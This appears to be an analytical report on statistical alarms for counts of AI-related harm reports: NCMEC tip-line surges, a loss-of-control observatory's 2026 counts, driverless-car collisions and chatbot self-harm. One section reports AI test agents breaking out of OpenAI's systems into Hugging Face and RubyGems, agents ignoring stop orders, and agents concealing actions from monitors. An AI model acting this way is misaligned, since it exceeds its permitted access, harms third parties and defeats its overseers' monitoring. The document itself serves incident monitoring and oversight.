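Amazon's count, by contrast, should fall. By August 2026, according to an update described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon had people check matches from the public web before reporting them. If the company had done this in 2025, it would have sent about 4,400 reports from its scans instead of 1.1 million. A sharp fall in its 2026 reports would therefore not be evidence that the web contains less abuse material.

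### Splitting counts by reporter

An alarm on the total number of AI-linked reports would have rightly gone off by early 2025, because the count needed review. Separate counts for each company would have immediately shown the reviewer that most of the increase came from one account. Without that breakdown, many readers spent six months treating the total as a measure of AI-generated images.

A dominant reporter also makes changes in other reporters' numbers hard to see. In the first half of 2025, Amazon's scans produced about 2,100 reports a day. Everyone else combined sent between 330 and 580 a day, depending on which half-year total is right. If the others had doubled their reports, the total would have risen by only 14 to 22 percent, and a change in Amazon's scanning could easily have cancelled out that rise.

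Removing the largest reporter may leave another that dominates the count. OpenAI sent 75,000 reports in those six months, more than two thirds of the reports left when Amazon's are subtracted from the 485,000. (With NCMEC's lower total, only about 60,000 are left, fewer than OpenAI supposedly sent, so the companies' figures must also have changed.) Each large reporter therefore needs its own baseline, and small ones can share one.

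Analysts could also count the companies with unusual numbers of reports instead of the reports themselves. Suppose 300 companies each have an alarm set at their own 100-month return level. About three alarms would go off by chance in an average month. If the companies' counts were independent, ten or more alarms in one month would have a return period of about 900 months. Amazon's surge would add only one alarm, however many reports it sent. But a new law or a change to the form would affect many companies at once, so even ten alarms would not establish that harm had risen.

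For AI incidents, the reporter can be an editor, a news outlet or a company. One editor's search produced all of the AI Incident Database's Kosovo entries, and an AI company that searches its own records for past incidents can likewise account for most of the reports in a count.

### A surge left in the baseline

A surge also causes a problem after it ends, because it raises the return level for as long as it stays in the baseline, as an old *Salmonella* outbreak does.

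Suppose a category has these monthly counts in each of three years: 6, 14, 9, 12, 5, 10, 13, 8, 15, 11, 7 and 10. The average is 10, and the variation is close to that of a Poisson distribution. The simple Farrington limit, with no trend and a nominal false-alarm rate of 1 percent, is 17.5, so a count of 18 sets off the alarm. Now suppose that one company's scan adds 60 reports to the last month of the second year, raising that month's count from 10 to 70. The average rises only to 11.7, but the variance grows more than tenfold and the limit rises to 36.4. A later month with 25 reports, which should be very rare, no longer sets off the alarm.

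The standard remedy is the Farrington method's second fit, which gives less weight to unusually high baseline counts. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* describes the rule that the UK's health security agency uses. For each past week, the program calculates a residual, which is the difference between the actual and fitted counts, adjusted for skew and scaled by the normal variation. If the residual is above 2.58, the week's weight becomes 1 divided by the square of the residual.

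In the example, the month with 70 reports has a residual of about 3.9 and gets a weight of 0.07. The second fit gives an average of 10.1 and a limit just under 20, so a month with 25 reports sets off the alarm again.

| Baseline | Lowest count that sets off the alarm |
|---|---|
| No surge | 18 |
| One surge month, full weight | 37 |
| One surge month, reduced weight | 20 |
| Three surge months, after the same rule | 56 |

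The remedy fails in the last row, where the scan lasts three months and each month has 70 reports. The surge raises the estimated variation so much that each month's residual is only about 2.4. This is below the 2.58 cutoff, so all three months keep their full weight. Amazon's surge lasted at least a year, which is far too long for this rule to work on a three-year baseline.

Another approach is to correct each suspicious count before it enters the baseline. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* does this automatically, based on each algorithm's detection limit. If the alarm in the example stored every count above its limit as 17, three surge months would add three 17s to the baseline instead of three 70s. When the cause is known, an analyst can do better by removing the responsible company's reports from the affected months and keeping everyone else's.

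Both remedies depend on the surge being temporary. In 2024 a US law, the REPORT Act, required companies to report child sex trafficking as well. The tip line received 5,976 trafficking reports in the first half of 2024 and 62,891 in the first half of 2025. It received roughly 43,000 in the second half of 2025, still about seven times the number from early 2024. An alarm that kept giving the months after the law less weight would still compare new counts with those from before it and go off every month, so the baseline has to start again after a lasting change in the rules.

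## Loss-of-control reports in the summer of 2026

Amazon's reports overwhelmed the tip line because that one company scanned its own files. In the summer of 2026, a security breach led AI companies, outside researchers and journalists to look at about the same time for similar cases of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits set by its users or developers. One public count of these cases almost doubled in July, the month of the breach.

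### The breach and the search that followed

The breach began during cybersecurity tests that OpenAI ran on several models with reduced safeguards. AI agents in the tests first broke into OpenAI's own research systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company investigated after an incident on 4 July, believed by 6 July that it had fixed the problem, and resumed training. Two days later the agents started again by another route. They eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

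Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, a few days after the company detected it, and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI published a disclosure on 21 July. OpenAI had not connected the breach with its tests until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* cites a Reuters investigation of 24 July in which sources said OpenAI had not noticed the breach for a week.

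The story then stayed in the news for months:

- 29 July: Hugging Face's in-depth report and a short update from OpenAI were the subject of an article by Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.
- 6 August: IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, discussed three recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. One had happened during testing that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted.
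- 27 August: Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, covered OpenAI's full technical report.
- 29 August: Newspapers reported that the Loss of Control Observatory, a British monitoring project, had counted more than 300 incidents in July.
- 12 September: Linford (2026), in *Independent Researchers Trace OpenAI's Agents to a May Attack*, described an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. Its test agents had uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public software registry, two months before the Hugging Face breach.
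- 21 September: Blake (2026), in *AI Misalignment Incidents OpenAI Disclosed Include*, reported six further disclosures by OpenAI.
- 26 September: Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relates. OpenAI had also paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July.

In October, Matias and Zhang (2026) wrote in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that AI developers had quickly found similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had discovered or disclosed before. In December, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

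### How the Observatory counts

The Observatory looks for loss-of-control incidents among ordinary users of AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, runs it with funding from the AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method, which relies on posts on X where people share screenshots of their conversations with AI systems or links to them. The Observatory mainly looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend, but it also counts related behavior such as ignoring an instruction.

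The data for the 2026 paper run from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and went through four steps:

1. A program searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a term for misbehavior or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. It collected 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep doubtful ones. That left 183,420.
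3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. A score of five or more went to 895 posts.
4. Software grouped posts about the same incident, and a further review corrected the larger groups. The result was 698 incidents.

Collecting posts catches cases that the press ignores. The AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of the 698 cases. A post can also reach the Observatory within minutes.

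But the scoring model gave most of the incidents, 516 of them, exactly the five points needed to qualify. Raising the threshold to six would leave 182. A new, slightly stricter version of the model could therefore cut the monthly count by more than half, even if AI systems behaved as before.

The incident count also depends on how posts are grouped. One incident, in which an agent deleted hundreds of a user's emails and ignored orders to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The review also counted five posts about Replit, an AI coding service, as five separate incidents. Judging by the appendix descriptions, two of these posts concern the same deleted database, two concern the same wiped codebase, and one is a round-up of several cases. The database deletion appears to be one that *Fortune* reported in July 2025, before the Observatory's data begin. These errors hardly affect a total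 of 698, but they would become more common if a wave of publicity led people to repost old cases.

The Hugging Face breach itself should not add to the count, because the method excludes experiments and tests. If the breach raised July's figure, it did so by changing what people noticed or posted.

### The comparison with general discussion

Between the first and last 32 days of the study, the number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with the number of X posts that passed the first screening, which rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number that combined AI with a negative reaction, which rose 1.3-fold. The growth factor for incidents was therefore almost three times that for general discussion of scheming.

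The two comparison counts are control series. A control series should respond in the same proportion as the incident series to everything that affects reporting, such as the number of people on X or how worried people are about AI, but not to the harm itself. If both conditions hold, dividing incidents by the control removes the effect of reporting and leaves the effect of harm, including harm from greater use.

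The screened posts don't meet the second condition because they include posts about the incidents themselves, such as the 112 about one deleted inbox. Adjusting for the screened posts therefore removes part of any real increase, as with the search index for deepfakes, and makes the Observatory's result too conservative.

The opposite error is possible if the people who report incidents differ from everyone else in the control. Suppose that 5 percent of the screened posts come from developers who use AI agents, that only they report incidents, and that their posts rise 4.9-fold while all other posts rise by about half. The control then rises 1.7-fold and the incidents 4.9-fold, as observed, although each developer post is as likely to describe an incident as before. Developers' posts could rise because more developers use agents or because developers have become more eager to post. Comparing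 incidents with general discussion of AI cannot separate these causes from a change in how the agents behave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that greater use and changes in reporting could both have contributed.

A regression on the daily counts gave a growth rate of about 47 percent a month. Adding both controls lowered the coefficient from 0.013 to 0.008 a day, which is growth of about 27 percent a month. The controls therefore explain a good part of the growth but leave most of it unexplained.

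The Observatory's own data may already contain a closer control, since posts about ordinary AI mistakes, such as false statements or garbled output, are among its lowest-scored posts. A count of these posts, limited to those with screenshots of coding agents, would come from much the same users and tools as the incidents and would also rise with agent use. This control would fail if newer models made fewer ordinary mistakes, because the ratio of incidents to mistakes would then rise even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

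### What an alarm would have signalled

The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an unsigned summary from Daily News, reports 306 incidents in July, up 93.67 percent from June, which implies 158 in June. It also reports a total of 1,664 incidents.

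If that total runs from October 2025 to the end of July 2026 and the method has not changed, subtraction fills in the spring:

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November to 8 February | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| 13 March to 31 May | About 500 | 6.3 |
| June | 158 | 5.3 |
| July | 306 | 9.9 |

July looks much less exceptional here than in the headlines. It only brought the daily rate back to where it had been in February and March, after a quieter spring and June. (The News International and Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) attribute all of the 1,600 or so incidents to 2026. In that case the spring rate was higher still, and June was even more of a dip.)

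The 319 incidents fell partly in February and partly in March, so July may still have been a record for a calendar month. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian article of 8 September, says that the last two months were both records. If the counting method stayed the same, June cannot be one of them, since either February or March must have had at least 160 incidents. So either the article means July and August, or the Observatory has changed how it counts.

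The return period of July's count depends almost entirely on the baseline:

| Baseline for July | Expected count | Chance of 306 or more | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| June's rate | 163 | Practically zero | Too long to state |
| February–March rate | 309 | 58% | 1.7 months |
| All five earlier periods and their spread | 168 | 12% | 8 months |
| February–March rate with growth of 47% a month | Over 1,800 | Practically 100% | 1 month |

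The first two rows assume a Poisson distribution. The third treats the five earlier rates as a small sample from a normal distribution, which is crude but allows for the large swings between periods. This gives a 100-month return level of about 550 for July, so an alarm set at that level would not have gone off. It would not have gone off in June either, when the count was slightly below the earlier average. A Farrington baseline would not be possible because it uses counts from the same season in past years, and the series is less than a year old.

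Press reports give no figure for August. Adding July to the baseline raises the 100-month level only slightly, to about 560. The French preprint's rule would be far more sensitive. An August count of 300 would trigger an alarm if the return period for 300 was at least two months, because July's count of 306 came only one month earlier. The same rule would not have triggered an alarm in July if no earlier calendar month had reached 306.

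### The first half of July

Hugging Face made its announcement on 16 July. Counting the reports posted before that date would show whether the rise began before the publicity. Press coverage gives no daily counts, but the test is simple enough to specify in advance.

At June's rate, the first 15 days of July would have 79 incidents. The chance of 113 or more would be about 1 percent, allowing for the overdispersion in the Observatory's winter data and the uncertainty in June's rate. If July's 306 incidents were spread evenly over the month, 148 would fall in those 15 days, well above 113. If the increase came entirely after the announcement, the daily rate must have jumped from 5.3 to about 14 for the rest of the month. These patterns differ enough that the Observatory could tell them apart using its existing data.

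The breach could not have caused a rise in reports that began before it, but other publicity could have. A rise that began afterwards would not prove that only attention had changed, since companies may have released new models or gained users in the same weeks.

### Episodes found months later

Each case from the companies' own tests has three dates that matter: when it occurred, when somebody discovered it, and when the public learned of it.

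| Case | Occurrence | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of OpenAI's own systems | Early July | By 6 July | By 6 August |
| Breach of Hugging Face | July | Week of 13 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July |
| Uploads to RubyGems | May | By September, by outside researchers | About 11 September |
| Tens of thousands of episodes | Unknown | By late September | 26 September |

The RubyGems uploads occurred first, but ordering the incidents by disclosure date makes the uploads look like a consequence of a problem that began in July. An alarm based on disclosure dates would place the uploads and the tens of thousands of episodes in September, just as an alarm based on entry dates would have placed the Kosovo incidents in June.

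OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a secondary report that the news monitor made from coverage of the Observatory's count. The monitor thus recorded more than 300 cases from July as a single entry in late August.

Correcting for reporting delay does not help here. A delay curve fitted in June would have shown the count for May as nearly complete, because nobody yet knew that companies and researchers would search their old records. That search changed the reporting delays for many old cases at once.

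Sorting the episodes by occurrence date is better, but a rise in the sorted counts could still come from increased exposure. Suppose a company finds 20,000 episodes from January to September, a period when its agent runs grew by 20 percent a month and the chance of an episode per run stayed constant. About 960 of the episodes would then fall in January and about 4,100 in September. If the company had also deleted some of its older logs, the increase would look even steeper.

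### More incidents and more searching

The case for a real rise is strongest for the serious incidents. The uploads to RubyGems in May, an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website in June, and the breach of Hugging Face all happened before 16 July. Publicity did not cause them, though it may have determined when people learned of some of them. Exposure was also growing. Matias and Zhang write that by early 2026 developers had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and that half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments.

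The Observatory's researchers also told *The Guardian* that a growing proportion of cases showed more severe signs of deception. If publicity mostly brings in minor cases, as one would expect with drug side effects, it should have lowered that proportion. The increase is therefore evidence of a real change, but only modest evidence, because users who have read about deception may also take more trouble to document it.

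The episodes that companies were examining in September, however, were found because the companies looked for them. The number found is better evidence of how incomplete the earlier records were than of whether the episodes had become more frequent. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of the Observatory's 2026 cases. Developers are also the people most likely to use Hugging Face and to have followed news of the breach, so a surge in posting after 16 July is plausible.

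Both explanations can be true. If incidents rose by 39 percent from June to July and the share that users posted also rose by 39 percent, the count would rise by 93 percent, which is almost exactly the observed increase. The winter figures are better evidence of a lasting increase than the July doubling, because they cover five months and come with control series. An alarm for July would have been a good reason to examine the daily counts, but the monthly total alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from more incidents.

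### Alarms on a laboratory's own logs

An AI company has information that no public database has: how many times its agents ran. It can therefore compare the number of episodes with the number it should expect from that volume:

expected episodes = number of runs × usual rate per run

Suppose a company's agents complete 2 million runs in one month, and its monitoring system flags 40 episodes. The next month has 3 million runs and 66 episodes. If the Poisson baseline stays at 40, a month with 66 or more episodes has a return period of over 800 years. Scaling the baseline by the number of runs raises it to 60, which shortens the return period to about four months.

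Logs also record when each episode occurred, and a company can search old and new logs in the same way. Suppose its old monitor flagged 40 episodes a month and a better one flags 80. If the new monitor also finds about 80 a month in the earlier logs, the company can use that as the baseline and won't mistake better detection for a surge. A retrospective search therefore helps build the baseline, although it would ruin a count of public reports. Large companies might also have enough runs for weekly or daily counts, which would provide a usable baseline within months instead of years.

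An agent that works for ten hours has more opportunity to misbehave than one that answers a single question, so it may be better to calculate the rate per hour or per action than per run. Security tests with reduced safeguards also need a separate baseline from ordinary customer use. Otherwise, a month with many such tests would set off the alarm.

Agents that work together violate the assumption that incidents are independent. According to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that about 700 AI systems had formed an informal "collective". Counting each system as a separate incident would raise a month's total from a normal 40 to 740 because of a single cause. A company should count this as one incident and record the number of agents separately as a measure of its size.

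The more serious problem is that a monitor can miss episodes, especially if the agents conceal what they are doing. Better concealment would lower the count and make the systems look safer. OpenAI's experience in July also shows that a company can find one incident and still miss the next. Human reviewers could check a random sample of unflagged runs each month to estimate what share of episodes the monitor misses and whether that share is changing.

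Outsiders would also have to trust the company's figures. The Observatory has called on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious loss-of-control incidents. A company could publish its monthly count of episodes, its number of runs and any changes to its monitor without releasing the logs, and an independent auditor could check the figures.

Complete figures from every large laboratory would still leave out agents that people run on their own computers with openly available models. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting partly for this reason. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No laboratory would have logs of the worm's runs, so an alarm for that kind of incident would still depend on public reports.

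## Driverless cars in California: reports per mile driven

Driverless cars in California are one of the few cases where outsiders can check a press-based count of AI incidents against complete records. Until April 2026, companies testing the cars there had ten days to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) about any collision that caused property damage, injury or death, and they had to report their mileage once a year. The DMV had received 915 collision reports by 9 January 2026 (California DMV, 2026).

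Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, where their driverless-car series has 75 incidents in 128 months. In 57 percent of the months there are none. The comparison starts in January 2019. From then on the database has between zero and four incidents a month and the DMV between zero and 22 collisions. (The paper counts 85 shared months, but the dates it gives span only 74.)

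### Correlation, phases and breaks

A correlation of 1 means that two series rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The monthly correlation between the database and the DMV is 0.123, so one series explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other. Because press coverage can lag behind a collision, Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series against each other by up to six months in either direction. The highest of the 13 correlations, 0.199, came with the database two months behind the DMV and was not statistically significant. If the series were unrelated and the shifts independent, at least one of the 13 would reach 0.199 about 40 percent of the time.

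The DMV's list averages 9.2 collisions a month from July 2019 to February 2025, with a standard deviation of 4.8. If every collision had the same one-in-twelve chance of entering the database, the correlation between monthly collisions and monthly database incidents would be only about 0.4, because there are so few incidents. The actual correlation is well below that, which suggests that the share of collisions entering the database changes from month to month.

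Abraham and colleagues then sorted the months of each series into their six phases, using the same rules for both. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3 percent of months. Chance alone would give 9.7 percent, based on how often each phase occurs in each series. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the agreement achieves:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

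That is barely better than chance, but the rules made a high score impossible. They put every month without an incident into a phase called "No Evidenced Occurrence", which covered 46 of the 85 months in the database and none in the DMV series. Those months could not match, so kappa could not exceed 0.40. In the other 39 months the series agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. (The DMV's list shows no collisions in April 2020, November 2020 or December 2023, so its series should have had a few empty months too.)

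The last comparison uses the same kind of search for level shifts, or changepoints, as the deepfake study. The search adds a changepoint only if it improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty. It found five changepoints in the DMV series and three in the database. Two dates, February 2021 and November 2024, appear in both. The database has no changepoint at the other three DMV dates, April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023. Abraham and colleagues think these three probably reflect changes in testing during the pandemic and the suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company.

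Even the two shared breaks could be a coincidence. Every break in both series falls a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the program tried only every fifth month. That leaves 14 possible dates, and three breaks placed on them at random would hit at least two of the DMV's five about 27 percent of the time. (The breaks in the deepfake study have the same spacing, so its March 2022 date is also approximate.)

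### Two lists of different events

The two sources differ partly because they count different things. The database's 75 incidents come from several jurisdictions and include Tesla crashes under human supervision, a case involving the Waze navigation app and wildfires, and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. The DMV's list contains many minor collisions. Alam, Zhang and colleagues report in *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots* that 27.4 percent of 970 California reports describe a rear-end crash involving a stopped driverless car, a kind of crash few newspapers would cover. A fairer test would compare the database's driverless collisions in California with the more serious DMV reports.

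But the Cruise case shows that a stricter selection would not remove the effect of publicity. In October 2023 one of the company's robotaxis reportedly struck and dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise suspended operations. The DMV's list has 40 Cruise collisions in 2023, the last on 27 October, and none afterwards. Because coverage surged, Abraham and colleagues' risk measure in the incident database was 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The rise was not statistically significant, but the measure would be expected to fall after a major operator took its cars off the road.

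### Miles as an offset

To account for mileage, an analyst can include it in a count regression as an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1 instead of estimated:

log(expected count) = log(miles) + a + b × month

The expected number of reports is then miles × e^(a + b × month). The regression estimates only the second factor, which is the rate of reports per mile.

Dividing each month's count by its miles also gives a rate, but the rate doesn't show how much driving it is based on. Suppose the true rate is 1.67 incidents per million miles. A month with 100,000 miles will usually have no incidents, but a single one would make its rate 10 per million. A trend line through monthly rates gives that 10 the same weight as any other month's rate, while a count model with an offset treats it as one incident where 0.17 were expected, which is not very surprising.

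Fixing the coefficient at 1 assumes that incidents grow in proportion to miles. Recent California figures allow a rough check. CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025) gives 4,498,066 test miles for the 12 months to November 2024, and a California DMV press release (2026) gives more than 9 million for the next 12 months. The DMV lists about 88 collisions in the first year and 136 in the second, so miles doubled while collisions rose by about 55 percent. The coefficient estimated from these two years is 0.63, with a margin of error that just includes 1. Safer driving would also make collisions rise more slowly than miles, and two years of data cannot distinguish that from a coefficient below 1.

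### When mileage doubles

In the year to November 2024, test cars averaged 7.3 collisions a month, and the monthly counts varied about as much as expected from a Poisson distribution. At that rate, a count of 15 or more has a return period of about 117 months, so 15 is a reasonable alarm level. July 2025 had 16 collisions and October had 15, so both months would have set off the alarm.

With an offset, the doubled mileage doubles the expected count. The table assumes that the miles were spread evenly over each year.

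| | Baseline mileage | Doubled mileage |
|---|---|---|
| Expected collisions per month | 7.3 | 14.7 |
| Chance of 16 or more | 0.37% | 40% |
| Return period of 16 | 22 years | 2.5 months |
| Lowest count with a return period of at least 100 months | 15 | 25 |

July's count goes from a once-in-22-years event to an ordinary one. The alarm level rises from 15 to 25 rather than doubling to 30, because random variation grows more slowly than the average.

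A denominator such as mileage is useful for an alarm only if it arrives about as quickly as the count. The DMV didn't announce the mileage for 2025 until February 2026, so an analyst reviewing July's collisions in August 2025 would have had to guess how far the cars had driven.

### A flat count and an uncertain fall in the rate

Abraham and colleagues have mileage data for December 2020 to November 2024. In those 48 months, the incident database recorded 39 driverless-car incidents and test cars in California drove 23.4 million miles, a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The raw count was almost flat, falling by 0.007 incidents a month. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, which would roughly halve it over four years, from about 2.2 to 1.1.

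This fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the rate had no trend, a slope at least this steep, up or down, would appear in about 27 percent of such series. The p-value implies a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 3.1 to a rise of about 0.9 incidents per million miles over the four years, so the cars could have become much safer or somewhat more dangerous.

Abraham and colleagues suggest that the number of incidents is due to growth in deployment rather than rising risk. The mileage does not clearly support this. Test miles rose sharply in the third year but fell by more than half in the fourth, to roughly the average of the first two years. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that their miles cover only California, while their incidents come from elsewhere too. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that driverless cars drove about 57 million miles across the United States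 in 2024, more than twelve times California's test mileage for about the same year. The figure of 1.67 is therefore not the incident rate of any particular group of cars.

### Experts instead of triggers

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical triggers on press-based counts are inadequate. They want panels of experts to decide which phase a type of incident is in, using the statistics as one input. They go further in their conference abstract, saying that expert reading of the same data "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

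The California comparison is good evidence against using automatic triggers on such sparse data. The evidence for panels is a single demonstration in which Abraham and colleagues served as the experts themselves. They set aside the Tesla incidents, focused on California, and assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that risk depends mainly on miles driven. They then read the reports for signs that a company had entered or left the market, and picked out Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise collision with several injuries in June 2022, and the Cruise pedestrian accident of October 2023.

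The first date falls before the comparison with the DMV begins. October 2023 is a reasonable match for one of the five DMV breaks, which came two months earlier. June 2022 is a weaker match because the nearest DMV break is six months earlier, and Cruise was already reporting collisions in 2019. The DMV lists 33 Cruise collisions in the 12 months before June 2022 and 37 in the 12 months starting that month, so little seems to have changed. At best, the reading recovered one break clearly and another loosely.

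Abraham and colleagues also made this reading with hindsight. They say they deliberately left out company safety reports, but they knew what had happened to Cruise and had the DMV series in the same paper. No independent panel repeated the exercise, and nobody decided in advance how close a date had to be to count as a match.

A more basic problem is that a panel cannot detect cars becoming more dangerous if it assumes they do not. An alarm is supposed to help find changes in underlying risk, but Abraham and colleagues accept that their reading identifies only changes in deployment.

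Experts also disagree with one another. Mengesha and colleagues asked small groups of people whether incidents matched a written definition. Average agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.56 for injuries involving driverless cars and 0.68 for chatbot cases. Choosing a phase requires more judgement than matching an incident to a definition. A proper trial would have several experts date the changes separately, using only the incident database, before seeing the DMV data. Their dates could then be scored alongside the program's.

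Anyone who knew that Cruise had stopped driving would not have mistaken the press coverage for a rise in collisions. This is a good reason to have experts review alarms, as French epidemiologists do for *Salmonella*, but it doesn't show that experts would notice a cluster without an alarm.

### Chatbots and self-harm

No regulator collects the equivalent of mileage for chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues therefore start with a monitoring question that has four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. Their main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of these conversations, per calendar year, the chatbot encourages such thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them.

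The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available. The method ranks evidence in four tiers:

- Tier 1: direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as crash filings.
- Tier 2: an estimate pieced together from partial sources and proxies.
- Tier 3: a plausible range from experts.
- Tier 4: no estimate, because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

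The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. The two trends then place the question in one of four trajectories:

- Escalating: harm per use rises, and use rises or stays level.
- Mitigating: use rises, and harm per use falls or stays level.
- Concentrating: use falls, and harm per use rises or stays level.
- Receding: harm per use falls, and use falls or stays level.

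If the evidence cannot establish one of the trends, the question is unclassifiable.

Mengesha and colleagues found only Tier 2 evidence for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that weekly US users of chatbots grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to all chatbots in both years. They estimated from OpenAI's tests that 60 percent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent after that.

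| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

The result is "mitigating" because total harm rose but harm per conversation fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence in this result as medium. When they varied the estimates within rough margins of error, 59 percent of the simulations came out as mitigating, 32 percent as unclassifiable and 10 percent as escalating.

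The whole improvement comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models. If other companies' chatbots handled about 35 percent of the conversations in 2025 and had not improved, the harmful share for that year would be about 43 percent instead of 33. Harm per conversation would still have fallen, but by much less. OpenAI also ran its tests on difficult conversations, so the true number of harmful responses could be far lower in both years.

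Even a rough exposure estimate can change how an incident count should be interpreted. If use had stayed level and nothing else had changed, 12 or more of the 14 incidents would fall in the second year only about once in 155 times. If use tripled, as estimated, the chance is 28 percent. The rise from 2 to 12 entries is therefore weak evidence that chatbots became more dangerous per conversation. Also, only six of the 12 entries are individual cases. Three are safety tests, and three combine many cases or describe a general pattern.

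For frontier AI as a whole, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* divides an index of incidents by an index of usage. It discusses biases in both indexes and recalculates the ratio with one or two of the underlying series left out. This shows whether the result depends on one of those series, but not whether they all share an error. Usage of AI agents is also hard to define. According to the paper, business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, and the length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Spending depends on prices as well as use, and a count of users doesn't reflect the increase in task length.

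### A break in the federal crash count

Mengesha and colleagues also apply their method to driverless cars nationwide, for which they have Tier 1 evidence of harm. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named companies to report certain crashes. Its data show 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The cars drove an estimated 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles.

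The reporting rules changed between those two counts. An amendment took effect on 16 June 2025, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains. The version it replaced, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), had applied only since May 2023. For driverless cars, three of the changes affect a count directly:

- Companies no longer have to report a crash with only property damage of $1,000 or less, unless the driverless car struck something or was the only vehicle involved.
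- When several companies know of the same crash, usually only one of them has to report it.
- Severe crashes are due within five days and the others in the middle of the following month, so recent counts of minor crashes are less complete.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the damage threshold was meant to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary driverless car, and that "fender benders" are less likely to give the agency something to act on. The California reports show that crashes into stationary driverless cars are common.

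As a rough bound, if the amendment removed 27 percent of reports from mid-June on, the old rules would have produced about 1,200 reports in 2025, or 6.4 per million miles. The mileage is also uncertain, because Mengesha and colleagues scaled up Waymo's miles using the average of two estimates of its share of all driverless miles, 49 and 68 percent. Using only the 68 percent estimate lowers the 2025 total to about 137 million miles. The two adjustments together give a rate of about 8.8 per million miles, not far below the 9.4 of 2024. The fall may well be real, but it is less certain than the Tier 1 label suggests.

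An alarm with an old baseline would become less sensitive. Suppose companies report an average of 80 crashes a month and the alarm is set at 102, which has a return period of about 100 months. If a quarter of crashes no longer need a report, the average drops to 60. Crashes would then have to rise by 70 percent, instead of about 28 percent, for the average to reach the alarm level. The analyst can restart the baseline in June 2025 or count only crashes that companies had to report under both the old and new rules, such as those in which an air bag deployed.

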